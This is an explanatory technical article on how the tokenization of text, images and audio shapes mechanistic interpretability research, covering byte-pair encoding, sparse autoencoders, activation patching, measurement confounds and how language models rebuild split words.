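# How Input Tokenization Affects the Interpretability of Neural Networks

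## What tokens, features and circuits are

Before a neural network processes text, an image or a recording, a fixed rule, the tokenization, splits the input into small units called tokens. Engineers choose this rule before training. Researchers who study the trained network read its internal state one token at a time, so where the input is split may determine what they can find.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and many image and speech models. The field's terms "feature" and "circuit" presuppose a sequence of tokens, so this section starts with tokens.

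### Cutting up text

Most language models use a subword tokenizer, which keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into pieces. A vocabulary of whole words has no entry for a word missing from the training text. Using single characters solves that problem but turns every sentence into a very long sequence. The usual way to build a subword tokenizer is byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method from the 1990s that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to machine translation.

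The procedure starts by splitting every word of a large text into characters and adding a marker at the end of each word. It then counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs within words and merges the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever it appears. It repeats the counting and merging until it reaches a number of merges chosen in advance. The final vocabulary contains the starting symbols plus one new symbol per merge.

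Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with a corpus of four words: low, lowest, newer and wider. Ten letters and the end marker (written here as ·) make eleven starting symbols. Several pairs tie for first place with two occurrences each, so the opening choice is arbitrary. Their four merges are:

1. r and · become r·
2. l and o become lo
3. lo and w become low
4. e and r· become er·

The vocabulary now has fifteen symbols. The word "lower" is not in the corpus, but the same merges split it into "low" and "er·", which happen to be a stem and an ending. The algorithm counts pairs and doesn't look for stems, so it will create a symbol for a meaningless run of letters just as readily. The real vocabulary in the same work included "safeguar", an intermediate step in building "safeguard".

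The designer chooses the number of merges. More merges mean longer tokens, shorter sequences and a bigger vocabulary; Sennrich and colleagues used 59,500 in one setting and 89,500 in another. *Optimizing Segmentation Granularity for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes this segmentation as pre-processing, and training the network afterwards does not change where the text is split.

Computers store each character of text as one or more bytes, and a byte has 256 possible values. In the common UTF-8 encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte and an accented one takes two. Some subword tokenizers, including the one for OpenAI's language model GPT-2, start their merges from bytes instead of characters. This method is called "byte-level BPE", a confusing name because the resulting vocabulary still consists of word pieces. A true byte-level model reads the raw bytes without merging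 them.

Here is the sentence "The café reopened." under three tokenizations. The byte count is exact, but the split into word pieces is illustrative, since every tokenizer has its own merges and many attach the space to the piece that follows it.

| Tokenization | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The / café / reopened / . | 4 |
| Word pieces (illustrative) | The / caf / é / re / opened / . | 6 |
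| Bytes | 3 for "The", 5 for "café", 8 for "reopened", 2 for the spaces, 1 for the full stop | 19 |

The word "café" has four letters but takes five bytes, because UTF-8 stores é as two bytes, 195 followed by 169, neither of which means é on its own. Granularity is the amount of raw input that one token covers. It is about three bytes in the second row and exactly one in the third.

### Cutting up images and sound

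Pictures have no words to merge, so the vision transformer of Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, lays a grid over the image and treats each square, or image patch, as one token. An image of $H \times W$ pixels with patches $P$ pixels on a side gives

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

tokens. For the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 49 patches at 32 pixels, 196 at 16 and 256 at 14. Halving the side of the patch quadruples the count. The grid pays no attention to content, and a border can run straight through a dog's eye. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also add one learned token that corresponds to no part of the picture, whose final vector stands for the image as a whole, so a model with 196 patches works on 197 positions.

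Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, processes sound in 30-second segments. It measures the strength of 80 frequency bands in a 25-millisecond window, then moves the window forward 10 milliseconds and measures again (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). This produces 3,000 slices per segment. Two small layers then mix neighbouring slices, and the second keeps only every other position, leaving 1,500 for the main part of the encoder (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Audio Models Efficiently*). These positions are the audio frames, one every 20 milliseconds.

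However, each frame covers more sound than its 20 milliseconds. It combines about five slices, which *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) calculates as spanning $25 + 4 \times 10 = 65$ milliseconds. Neighbouring frames therefore share about 45 milliseconds of audio, whereas word pieces and image patches do not overlap. Whisper also has a second tokenization, because its decoder writes the transcript in word pieces. The English-only versions use GPT-2's tokenizer for these.

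### What happens to a token inside a transformer

A transformer computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, so it first converts each token into one. For text, the model uses the token's number to look up a row in an embedding table, which has one learned row per vocabulary entry. The piece "re" gets the same row in "reopened" as in any other word that the tokenizer splits after "re". An image patch has no vocabulary entry, so the model multiplies the patch's pixel values by a learned matrix instead. A patch 16 pixels square with three colour channels has 768 of these values. For both text and images, the model also needs information about each token's position in the sequence.

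From there on, each position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers can examine each term in this sum separately, which is a large part of why transformers are tractable to study.

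Attention carries information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head compares a "query" computed at one position with a "key" computed at every position, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add a mix of information to the stream. A head has one weight for every pair of positions, so it has 36 for the six word pieces above and 361 for the nineteen bytes. (A language model that predicts the next token sets the weights on later positions to zero.) The feed-forward layer, or MLP, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and projects the result back to the original size. The numbers in the longer list are usually called the model's neurons. After the last layer, a language model turns the final vector into a score, called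 a logit, for every possible next token.

Only attention moves information between token positions. If the tokenizer splits "reopened", no position represents the whole word at the start, so the layers have to combine the pieces, a process researchers call detokenization.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in its activations. In the standard example from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. When several features are present, the activation is the sum $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ its strength. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use this notation in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where they consider three definitions of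 "feature" and find none fully satisfactory. Barez and colleagues add a causal requirement that pushing the activations along the direction should change the model's behaviour in the matching way. They also treat straight directions as a useful approximation, since some features seem to have a more complicated shape.

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other. A network can store more than $d$ features by letting their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When many features were active at once, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, it kept all five and arranged them in a pentagon.

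The geometry shows why features must rarely be active together. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. Suppose one feature is active at strength 1 and a later layer reads off all five directions. It gets 1 for the active feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two on the far side. A nonlinear function can remove the negative values and, with a modest threshold, the 0.31s, leaving only the active feature. If two features that are not neighbours are active together, each reads only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62, so a threshold can no longer pick out the active ones. Superposition works as long as such collisions are rare, and how often they happen must depend partly on how much input a position covers. A 32-pixel image patch may contain an ear, some whiskers and a bit of sofa, whereas a byte of English text is a single letter. That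 alone is a reason to suspect that tokenization matters, though it doesn't show in which direction or by how much.

A unit such as a neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and monosemantic if it responds to one. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemanticity is an observation about a unit, and superposition is one explanation of it. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

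### Sparse autoencoders and L0

If directions carry the meaning and neurons do not line up with them, researchers need another way to find the directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the basic version set out by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of coefficients $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

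$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $z$ is usually much longer than $x$, and each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one dictionary entry, a candidate feature direction. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

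The first term penalises an inaccurate copy. The second penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

L0 is the number of coefficients that are not zero. For $z = (0,\ 2.1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.4,\ 0)$ the L0 is 2, while the L1 sum in the penalty is 2.5. Researchers care about L0, but it changes in jumps and its slope is almost always zero, so training by small adjustments can't minimize it directly. The L1 penalty is a substitute, but it also shrinks coefficients that should stay large. Gao and colleagues avoid this by replacing the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the others to zero, so the designer chooses L0 directly. With a dictionary of 32,768 entries and $k = 32$, both values from their experiments, the SAE describes each position, and hence each token, with one entry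 in every 1,024.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes an SAE dictionary entry that activates mostly on apostrophes. Deleting it from the residual stream mainly lowers the score of a following "s", as in "let's". It does not activate on all apostrophes; other entries cover the ones in "we'll" and "don't". Entries can also be polysemantic. An SAE does not label its entries, so a person, or now often another language model, has to look at the tokens that activate an entry and guess what it represents.

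### Circuits, activation patching and probes

Features describe what a model represents at a given point. A circuit is the subset of the model's parts, with the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour. One much-studied behaviour is completing "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In the smallest version of GPT-2, the circuit for this consists of attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

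To find out which parts belong to a circuit, researchers use activation patching, which has nothing to do with image patches. They copy an internal activation from one run of the model into another and watch the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
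2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and note the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the saved one.

If "Paris" comes back in the third run, that component matters for the answer. A common score is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", rescaled so that 0 means the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery. For example, if the difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after patching, the component recovers half the gap. Activations can also be copied from the corrupted run into the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes the two directions because copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests which ones are enough to restore a behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests which ones break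 it. When Zhang and Nanda corrupt a prompt by swapping words, they use replacements with the same number of tokens so that the positions in the two runs line up.

Researchers also use a simpler method, the probe, which is a small classifier, often logistic regression, trained to read one property from a model's activations. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that receives the vector at the final token of a text and has to decide whether the name in the text belongs to a basketball player. If it succeeds on names it has not seen, the information is present in that vector. Showing that the model uses the information takes an intervention such as patching. The experimenter also has to choose which token's vector to read. This is easy when the tokenizer leaves a name whole, but when it splits a name into four tokens, the vector at the first token in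 a left-to-right model cannot reflect the other three.

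## How to tell whether a tokenization makes a model easier to interpret

If a byte-level model has cleaner features than a subword model, or the reverse, the tokenization may be the reason, but so may differences in the training data, the size of the models or the settings of the sparse autoencoder. Even after ruling these out, a researcher still has to separate the tokenizer's own effects, because a new tokenizer changes four things about a model at once.

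### What changes along with the tokenizer

Tokenization most obviously changes how much raw input each position receives. A subword model that splits "reopened" into "re" and "opened" receives six letters at the last position, while a byte-level model receives only "d" there and has to use attention to get the rest from earlier positions.

The tokenizer also determines what the model has to predict at each position. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained byte-level and subword transformers with a billion parameters each and measured the loss on each byte of a text, dividing the subword model's loss on each word piece evenly among its bytes. The loss was below 0.001 bits on 23.3 percent of the bytes for the byte-level model and 1.5 percent for the subword model. The rest of a word is often obvious after the first few letters, so a byte-level model alternates between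 hard predictions and very easy ones, while a subword model makes one prediction for the whole piece. When the researchers averaged the byte-level losses over each word piece, the two models' loss distributions were nearly the same. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that token size is therefore as much a part of the training target as of the input, and they test this by giving a model different tokenizations for its input and its target.

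A word piece covers about four bytes on average, so a byte-level model also uses about four times as many positions for the same text. Because every layer runs at every position, the byte-level model does far more computation per sentence with the same number of parameters.

The fourth change is in what the embedding table stores before the first layer runs. The subword model of Wang, Luo and colleagues has 49,152 rows in its table, and their byte-level model has 256. A row for "bank" can store a good deal about banks, which a row for "b" cannot. Some of this stored information appears in sparse autoencoders. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) covers 3.9 million dictionary entries from six models, and 91 percent of the single-token entries for GPT-2 Small are in layer 0. Designers can also restore part of the table in a byte-level model. Wang, Luo and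 colleagues add "hash embeddings", which look up learned vectors for short runs of bytes, so byte-level models can differ in how much they store in advance.

### Measures and what they miss

Researchers use several partial measures of interpretability, and changing the tokenizer can shift most of them for reasons that have little to do with how understandable the model is.

L0, the number of active dictionary entries at a position, can only be interpreted alongside the quality of the reconstruction. A common measure of quality is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that, in the first layer of a single image model, weakening the sparsity penalty tenfold raised L0 from 57 to 598 and explained variance from 0.892 to 0.987. A fair comparison therefore measures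 L0 at the same explained variance, or compares the whole curves of L0 against explained variance. Even then, a low L0 shows only that the description is short, and the entries in it may be unintelligible.

A second measure is the share of dictionary entries that respond to only one token. Researchers usually want this to be low, since an entry that fires on every "the" reveals little beyond the input. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) estimates that 35 to 45 percent of the entries in one set of autoencoders reconstruct common single tokens, and suggests that these entries reflect the statistics of the training text more than anything interesting inside the model. The measure can't be reliably compared across tokenizers. An entry for "the" counts as single-token in a subword model, but the same entry in a byte-level model responds to the end of a three-byte pattern, so it isn't counted. The byte-level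 model would therefore score better without representing anything different.

Monosemanticity scores are meant to measure whether the inputs that activate a unit belong together. For images, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) averages the similarity of every pair of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. In a study with 71 people, the score matched human judgement 79 percent of the time, ranging from 56 percent when two units had close scores to 94 percent when their scores were far apart. A separate image model computes the similarities, so the score depends on how that model represents images. For text, the usual method is to have a language model describe an entry from examples, then test whether the description predicts where else the entry activates. A good result is weaker evidence than it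 sounds, because autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can also yield plausible descriptions, as Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) note in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*.

A neuron that responds to both the financial and the riverside senses of "bank" may look polysemantic because it is responding to the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) found more overlap between active neurons in pairs of sentences that shared a word but not a meaning than in pairs that shared a meaning but not a word. This held in all nine models tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Between 18 and 36 percent of the active autoencoder features blended two senses of a word, and making the dictionary four times larger hardly changed this in GPT-2. A tokenizer that keeps "bank" whole gives both senses the same initial embedding. Some apparent superposition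 could therefore be an effect of the vocabulary, and a tokenizer that splits words differently might change measured polysemanticity without changing the amount of superposition in the model.

High probe accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the property. It also doesn't show that a person could find the property, because an ordinary probe may combine thousands of numbers. A stricter test limits the probe to a single dictionary entry. The position the probe reads also matters more when tokenizers differ. For a fair comparison, the probe should read the vector at a point where each model has received the same text, such as the end of the word.

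For circuits, the usual measure is size at a given faithfulness, meaning the number of components researchers must keep, with the rest ablated, to preserve, say, 90 percent of the model's logit difference on a task. But a circuit's size may not reflect how simple its algorithm is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites evidence that larger models need more components to carry out the same algorithm. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai and Geva, 2026) shows that one circuit can merge several distinct mechanisms and remain about as faithful as separate circuits would be.

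The result also depends on the unit that researchers count and on how common the input tokens are. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components recur across examples but look much alike for different tasks, while circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), changing only the frequency of the input tokens led the search methods to structurally different circuits for the same computation. A new tokenizer could have the same effect, because it changes the frequency of nearly every token.

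### Active features per token and per byte

L0 has one more defect, and this one can reverse a conclusion. It counts active entries per position, but positions in different models cover different amounts of input. Converting it takes one multiplication:

$$\text{L0 per raw unit} = \text{L0 per token} \times \text{tokens per raw unit}.$$

For text, the raw unit is a byte. In a hypothetical comparison, a subword model with four-byte tokens has an L0 of 60 and a byte-level model has an L0 of 30, both at the same explained variance.

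| | Subword model | Byte-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per token | 60 | 30 |
| Tokens per byte | 0.25 | 1 |
| Active features per byte | 15 | 30 |
| Activations in 1,000 bytes of text | 15,000 | 30,000 |

The byte-level model has half as many activations per position as the subword model, but twice as many per byte. It would need an L0 of 15 to match the subword model's total over a whole text. For images, the raw unit can be the whole picture. The CLIP autoencoder with an L0 of 57 has about 2,860 activations per image because the model has 50 positions.

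The most relevant count depends on what the researcher wants to do. Someone inspecting a single position has 30 active features to read in the byte-level model and 60 in the subword model. Someone explaining a whole passage has twice as many activations to deal with in the byte-level model, though the count per byte may exaggerate the work. A feature for French text stays active through a whole word, so it is counted once in a four-byte token and four times in four single-byte positions. If 20 of the 30 features in the example stay active for all four bytes and the other 10 are new at each byte, the four positions use 20 + 4 × 10 = 60 distinct features, the same number as the subword model. It would make sense to report the number of distinct features per stretch of text alongside the other two counts.

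### Sparsity that the researcher sets

This arithmetic doesn't help if the researcher chose the L0, as in a TopK autoencoder. Two models examined with $k = 64$ will both have an L0 of about 64, whatever their tokenizers, so the match isn't evidence about either model. The researcher can instead measure how well 64 entries reconstruct each model's activations. With an L1 penalty, L0 partly reflects the model, but it is informative only together with the explained variance.

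Two autoencoders with the same L0 can also differ in how many active entries they use per token. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on one language model, with one tokenizer, and varied only what the autoencoder read. One read single tokens, and another read the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. Both had an average L0 of 128, meaning 128 active entries per input, so the chunk version had only 0.25 to 4 active entries per token, depending on chunk length. In a random sample of 1,000 entries from each dictionary, the share that responded to a stable concept, and not just to a phrase or punctuation pattern, was 17.2 percent for the single-token version and 34.8 percent for the chunk version. So if a model with long tokens had more abstract features than a byte-level one, the longer reading unit alone might explain the difference.

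### Other differences between the models

Most published models with different tokenizers also differ in their training data, parameter count and length of training, and some of these differences can't be removed entirely. For example, with vectors of 2,048 numbers, an embedding table of 49,152 rows has about 100 million parameters and one of 256 rows has about half a million, so two models with these tables can't have both identical layers and the same total parameter count.

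Training length has the same problem. A byte-level model processes about four times as many positions as a subword model to read the same text, so with the same computation it gets through much less text. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that byte-level models predicted text better at equal parameter counts, but subword models did better at equal training compute. Running the subword models' layers four times closed most of the gap at equal parameter counts. Which model seems easier to interpret could also easily depend on what is held equal.

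The amount of data used to train the autoencoder is another confound. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million activation vectors. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million vectors recovered only 2 percent of the 500-million version's features under a strict matching rule, and one trained on 50 million recovered 29 percent. Reconstruction and probing scores barely changed. Five million vectors come from about 20 megabytes of text in a subword model but 5 megabytes in a byte-level one, so a comparison of tokenizers needs to specify whether the autoencoders were trained on the same number of vectors or the same amount of text.

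The random seed is the most awkward confound. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 dictionary entries on one feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The autoencoders processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the seed that set their initial weights. Dictionary entries have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each entry in one dictionary with a unique partner in the other to maximize the total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

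By this rule, dictionaries trained from two different seeds shared 42 percent of their entries. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of the entries in each dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For larger dictionaries, with 131,000 entries trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, the overlap between two seeds was only 30 percent. Bigger dictionaries and a higher $k$ lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity.

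Entries that recurred across seeds had better descriptions on average, but some unshared entries were also meaningful. For example, one dictionary had a well-defined entry for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to stray characters inside longer words. A single autoencoder evidently misses many features that a person would recognise.

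Gerasimov and colleagues found a milder version of the problem with 96 seeds on GPT-2. They used a looser rule that compares only decoder directions, and an entry had a match in about three quarters of the other runs on average. The unstable entries activated rarely and had little effect on the model's predictions. They also tended to respond to surface forms. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automatic descriptions, against 11 percent for stable entries. These results are reassuring about the features that most affect predictions, but less so for a study of tokenization, because a new tokenizer changes how words are split into fragments. A difference between two tokenizers is weak evidence unless it is clearly larger than the difference between two seeds.

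### The ideal experiment

A convincing test would start with several models that have the same architecture, training text and initial weights, as far as the vocabularies allow, and differ only in the tokenizer. The tokenizers would range from bytes to long word pieces, and the experimenters would compare the models once with equal text and once with equal computation. For each model, they would train autoencoders on activations from the same documents, at several sparsity levels and with several seeds. They would compare L0 at equal explained variance, per token and per byte, and also count the distinct features per stretch of text. They would apply probes at positions where the models had received the same text, and search for circuits using the same tasks and faithfulness threshold. To separate the four effects of a tokenizer, they would need to change some models further, for example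 by testing a byte-level model with and without a lookup table for common words.

Suitable models already exist, including the 14 in *TokSuite* (2025), which differ only in their tokenizers. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares the bits per byte of 123 models spanning 54 tokenizers, and *NucEL* (2025) compares the task performance of a DNA model using single letters, six-letter blocks and byte-pair encoding. But eight literature searches covering text, bytes, image patches and DNA found no study that applies the same tools for analyzing features or circuits to such a set of models.

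In another experiment, Wang, Luo and colleagues ran some layers of their trained models on a shortened sequence in which one averaged vector stood for about four tokens. In the byte-level model, 7 of the 28 layers could run this way with almost no loss on downstream tasks. The subword model got substantially worse almost everywhere they tried it. This suggests that the byte-level model groups nearby bytes into units of its own. However, the byte-level model may just have had practice with averaged vectors, because it received averages of four neighbouring embeddings for the first 30 percent of its training and the subword model did not. Also, if each averaged vector in the subword model stood for about four word pieces, it had to represent more than a dozen bytes.

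## How text models rebuild words from word pieces

Subword models also form units that their tokenizer doesn't supply. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into n/ort/he/astern, and it splits "Hawaii" into two pieces but "hawaii" into four. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) give these examples in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* and note that such splits usually do little visible harm to a large model's performance.

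The model's layers make up for the splits through detokenization, which builds a representation of the whole word from its pieces. As in the ordinary use of context, attention carries information from earlier positions. In "river bank", the vector for "bank" picks up information about the river, which only narrows the meaning "bank" already has. But the last of the four pieces of "northeastern" is "astern", which means behind a ship. The model has to replace that meaning with the meaning of the whole word, which none of the pieces has.

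### Evidence for an inner lexicon

The idea dates from 2022, when interpretability researchers noticed neurons in early layers that fire on the last piece of a split word. One of these neurons responded to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into Libert/arian, as Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) recount in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*. A few neurons are little evidence of how general the process is, but two studies from 2024 covered thousands of words.

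In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) began by testing whether Llama 2 7B represents real words differently from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words of two to four pieces and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, keeping each piece in a position where it normally occurs, so that "ing" stayed at the end. A simple classifier then separated words from nonwords by comparing the vector at the last piece with the most similar vectors in its training set. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers and reached 89 percent in layer 13. At the second-to-last piece of longer words, accuracy was only 61 percent, so the signal depends on the word being complete and not just on pieces that often occur together.

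They then tried to identify the word itself. They took words that the tokenizer keeps whole, split them at random ("cats" into ca/ts, for example), and looked for the embedding table row closest to the vector at the last piece. In layer 15, this was the original word's row more than 80 percent of the time. With typos instead of random splits, the figure was about 40 percent.

Words that the tokenizer always splits have no row of their own in the embedding table. For these words, the researchers inserted the last piece's vector into a new prompt to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the right word in 64 percent of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6 percent of the words, no layer's vector worked. Either the model has no single vector for these words or the prompt can't extract it.

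Kaplan and colleagues also proposed how the model rebuilds a word. In the first two or three layers, the last piece of a two-piece word attends strongly to the piece before it. That attention then falls by up to 90 percent, and the MLPs add vectors that resemble the whole word. When the researchers deleted these vectors, the share of split words they could identify dropped from 85 to 18 percent, while deleting the same number of random vectors made almost no difference. That result is partly circular, because they chose which vectors to delete by their resemblance to the word and then measured resemblance to the word. A test with split country names avoids this problem. The model named the right capital 88 percent of the time before any deletions, 74 percent after random ones and 41 percent after targeted ones. The researchers concluded that the model has an "inner lexicon" larger than the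 tokenizer's vocabulary.

Feucht and colleagues found different evidence of the same process. They trained linear probes to predict, from the vector at one position, the token there and the tokens before it. The probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of a split word or of a name such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. They call this "erasure" and suggest that the representation of the word overwrites the pieces, though a failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is gone. They also used the size of the drop to list the words in each model's implicit vocabulary. The list contained less than 2 percent of the split words in their texts for Llama 2 7B and about 0.1 percent for Llama 3 8B, so erasure is a poor way to detect individual words.

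### Measuring whether a split word comes back together

Neither study could say which part of a layer does what. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, addressed this with an experiment on Llama 2 7B. They started from 8,933 English words that the tokenizer keeps whole and ran each word twice, once whole and once artificially split. The whole word shows what the split version should produce. Their measure of success, which they call canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two vectors late in the model:

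$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\big(h_{30}^{\text{split}},\ h_{30}^{\text{whole}}\big)$$

Here $h_{30}^{\text{split}}$ is the residual stream at the last piece in layer 30. Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so layer 30 is the second-to-last of 32 and layer 1 is the second.

Take two splits of "advanced". After ad/vanced, the model's predictions for the next token are almost the same as after the whole word, with continuations such as "technology". After advance/d, it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". A linguist would prefer the second split, which separates the stem from the ending, but it is the one that fails. Here are two more words from the same work:

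| Input | Canonicity | Three likeliest next pieces |
|---|---|---|
| shown (whole) | – | in, on, below |
| sh/own | 0.96 | in, on, below |
| show/n | 0.29 | ights, roll, eth |
| median (whole) | – | household, income, sal |
| med/ian | 0.92 | et, income, of |
| media/n | 0.26 | ation, in, ama |

These are extreme cases, chosen from the words with the largest gap between their best and worst splits. But canonicity tracks the model's behaviour more generally. The most likely next token was the same as for the whole word in 78 percent of the splits in the top fifth by canonicity, and in 24 percent of those in the bottom fifth.

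### Separating attention from the MLP

Whether a model rebuilds a split word depends on both pieces, so Busigin and Pinter built more than 12,000 pairs of split words that share one piece. In each pair, one split succeeds and the other fails. About half the pairs share the last piece, like po/or (canonicity 0.91) and err/or (0.48). The rest share the first piece, like fo/lder (0.94) and fo/od (0.51).

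They then used activation patching, copying one component's output at the second piece from the successful run into the failed one. In the first example, this tests whether a run that received err/or ends up with the vector for "poor". The score is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes.

In po/or and err/or, the second position starts with the same piece, "or", so any difference between the runs at that position must have come from the first piece through attention. In one check on these pairs, patching the attention output of layer 1 raised the average similarity to the successful word from 0.44 to 0.69. The average in the successful runs was 0.91, so the patch closed 53 percent of the gap, more than patching any other single component did.

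The words fo/lder and fo/od share their first piece, and patching the same attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap. The two outputs were already nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Patching the output of layer 1's MLP closed 53 percent of the gap.

Busigin and Pinter therefore describe two stages. If attention had already assembled the word, its output would differ between "folder" and "food", and copying it would help. Attention evidently delivers information about "fo" only, and the MLP then combines this with the piece at its own position. However, the MLP's output may also carry information about "lder" alone, so part of the second 53 percent could come from copying that piece. Patching from another word with the same ending, such as "holder", would help to separate the two effects. The pairs with the same last piece provide some evidence that copying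 that piece is not the whole effect, because their MLP outputs can differ only through what attention has delivered. Patching these outputs still closed up to 28 percent of the gap, in layer 2.

The attention step is much more important for split words than for ordinary context. Busigin and Pinter applied the same patch to pairs of ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". The patch closed 6.2 percent of the gap for phrases and 50.8 percent for split words, on a measure that works for both. It also changed the model's predictions. The most likely next token after a split word matched the one predicted after the whole word in 27.6 percent of runs with the patch, compared with 3.5 percent without it and 3.9 percent with a patch from an unrelated word.

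### What the two stages compute

Most of the attention signal comes from three heads in layer 1. Head 27 alone closes 17 percent of the gap, and heads 24 and 28 together close 7 percent. Patching all three at once closes 39 percent, well above the 24 percent those effects add up to, so the heads act jointly. Their output, which Busigin and Pinter describe as a nudge, points only slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053.

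To study the MLP, they multiplied its layer-1 output at the last piece by a factor between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at the normal value of 1, then declined at higher factors. They take this smooth rise as evidence that the MLP doesn't look up each word in a stored list. That conclusion seems too strong, because scaling the output of a lookup could also change the result gradually. The disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues is also smaller than it sounds, since Kaplan's group describes its lexicon as a "soft" one that combines several vectors for each word. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in most of the six models it covers, combining pieces has the same geometry as adding their vectors, which fits a gradual combination better than a lookup.

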